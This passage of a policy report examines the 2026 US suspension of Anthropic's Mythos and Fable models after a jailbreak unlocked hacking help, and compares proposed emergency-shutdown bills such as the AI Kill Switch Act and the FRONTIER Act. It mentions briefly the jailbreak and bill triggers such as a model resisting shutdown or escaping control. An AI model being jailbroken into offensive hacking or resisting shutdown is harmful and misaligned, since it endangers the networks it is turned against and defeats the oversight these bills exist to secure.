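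SC Media reports that the signatories considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which should not count as an offensive ability. They also said users could get similar help from GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", which they said no real risk justified.

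These arguments are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi were nearly as good as the Mythos models, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. If the Mythos models were much better, defenders lost more, but attackers would also have gained more. The signatories can reconcile the arguments by saying that the models were similar in the abilities the jailbreak unlocked but differed in other useful ones. Anthropic's tests are consistent with that explanation, but supporting it requires evidence about the full range of Mythos's abilities, which few outsiders had.

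The signatories' independence makes them somewhat more credible. They included executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google, and Google competes with Anthropic. But many signatories were also customers who wanted the models back, and having many signatories is no substitute for a test that others can repeat.

Customers' reports show a real loss but don't measure it. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now runs an advisory firm, said many companies were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses, and that the halt cut into the short time they had before attackers caught up. She added that restrictions on foreign nationals can split security teams and push people toward less visible workarounds. More than 100 American institutions got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, which limited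 the damage for them. Nobody has publicly identified a break-in that happened because a defender lacked the model, and such a case would be hard to prove.

Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, thought officials didn't need to restrict Mythos yet, because there is a large gap between understanding a vulnerability and carrying out an attack with it. But he thought they might need to later.

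OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept cooperating with the government, although an unnamed legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might stop cooperating voluntarily with government testers because Anthropic had cooperated and still lost its models. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 and later submitted Astra for review, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access. Fear may explain some of this cooperation. If so, developers might let officials test their models but volunteer less about the flaws they discover on their own.

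### Proposals to replace the letter

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed several procedures for blocking a dangerous model, including two House bills from July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders before any harm occurs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

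In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate proposal to let the government block models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators had not released their text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

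Anthropic made its own suggestion in an October 15 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked a panel of experts for ideas on AI safety rules. The company wants officials to be able to go to court to block a model if a review has found that it poses a "serious risk", CNA reports. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a draft federal bill with a much higher threshold that Anthropic also circulated that month.

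| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Deadlines | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing, such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping control, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | None stated; the secretary "determines" that an incident occurred | Order has no end date | To the department within 48 hours, with an answer in five days; to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order |
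| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; the secretary must justify the order at a hearing | Provisional order ends after 45 days, final order after 90 unless renewed | Fast hearing, then federal district court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit |
| Senate proposal | Model deemed unsafe | The government, with details undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Federal court |
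| Anthropic's October 15 letter | A review finds a "serious risk" | A court, at the government's request | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Not reported | Evaluators must report such a danger within 72 hours | Not reported |

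Anthropic has an interest in a procedure that would have made the June order harder to issue. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

### What would have happened on June 12

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the problems of June, although Lieu's office says it addresses them. An emergency order under the bill requires an incident that has already occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, but no official has publicly identified an attack that used it. Carson, who supports the bill as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as letting the government act on a "credible risk", but in the text that phrase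 applies to the shutdown tools that companies would have to maintain.

The department could have tried to use the bill's broad definition of loss of control, which covers a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A jailbroken Fable that helped someone break into a bank's network might fit, but officials would still have needed a case that occurred outside testing. The bill is also ambiguous about which companies it covers. A company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, Fable would be exempt because it earned nothing in 2025, and so would every other new model.

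If the department had overcome these obstacles, it could have issued an order that evening. Anthropic would have had until June 14 to ask for reconsideration, with Fable offline in the meantime. The department would have had to answer by June 19, and silence would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic would have had until August 11 to go to the D.C. Circuit. Without an end date, the shutdown could have lasted much longer than the real one. But the order would have had to be proportionate, and the department would have had to report its reasons to Congress.

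Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable posed a present or impending risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. He could hardly have done so honestly if Fable had only found a few minor flaws, as Anthropic said, but he might have if it had given users Mythos's full hacking abilities, as officials told Fox Business. For a cyber weapon, the definition in US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", so Anthropic could have pointed to the eight other models. The government would have replied that the Act's separate exclusion for public information does not cover information that comes only from another AI model.

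Unless the danger was too urgent, Lutnick would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the flaw. That would have produced a record of whether the company refused, which the two sides still dispute. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, so the deadline would not have brought Fable back before June 30. But Anthropic would have gained a stated reason, stated conditions for lifting the order, and a hearing at which Lutnick had to defend it. An order that simply suspended the model would also have avoided the problem of identifying foreigners.

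The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited a different reason, diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could do the same and argue that export letters remain available. Anthropic's draft bill is meant to prevent this by forbidding any other federal office to halt a model on its own, though officials could still argue that requiring a license doesn't halt a model.

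No one can say exactly what the Senate proposal would have done. If it let the government block a model only before its release, it would have come too late for Fable, which had launched three days earlier. The negotiators were also considering requiring developers to take reasonable care and letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof and send in government auditors. Under those provisions, Lutnick could have demanded proof on June 12, and Anthropic would have answered with its thousands of hours of testing while the model stayed online.

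Under Anthropic's October proposal, the government would have had to go to a judge that Friday evening. The judge could have issued a temporary order within hours, but a hearing on Monday, June 15, seems more likely, and in that case Fable would have stayed available over the weekend. The judge could have read Amazon's report, heard Anthropic's reply and seen any secret evidence in private. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, so the government might have won a short suspension, but it would have had more trouble defending a restriction on every foreigner in the world. The draft bill's threshold would have made even a short suspension difficult to win.

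Asking a judge first would take those two or three days. Anthropic's own *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, lists a compromise in which emergency measures take effect at once but end after a set period unless a court upholds them. With a seven-day period, for example, Lutnick could have shut Fable down on June 12 but would have had to persuade a judge by June 19. This keeps most of the speed that officials value and answers most of Carson's complaint. But every customer would still have lost access to Fable for a week if the government turned out to be wrong.

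In the letter to Newsom, Anthropic also opposed requiring "kill switches" for entire models and preferred to disable a problematic agent or cut off a particular customer. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows such narrower steps, including suspending single accounts. Anthropic had already shown in June that it can switch off a whole model in an evening, so a requirement to keep that ability would add little burden. It has more reason to fear who could order it to use the switch, and on what evidence.

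### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Everett and Gold report that the Senate talks had stalled by September 29 and that Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only after the election. By November he was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse.

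Lieu plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress, Crowell & Moring says. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would override only state AI laws that are less strict, and her Republican co-author had not accepted that change by the end of November. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* finds no clear agreement on what a final law would contain.

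Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump's remark about existing authorities suggests he would not sign new rules for AI developers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
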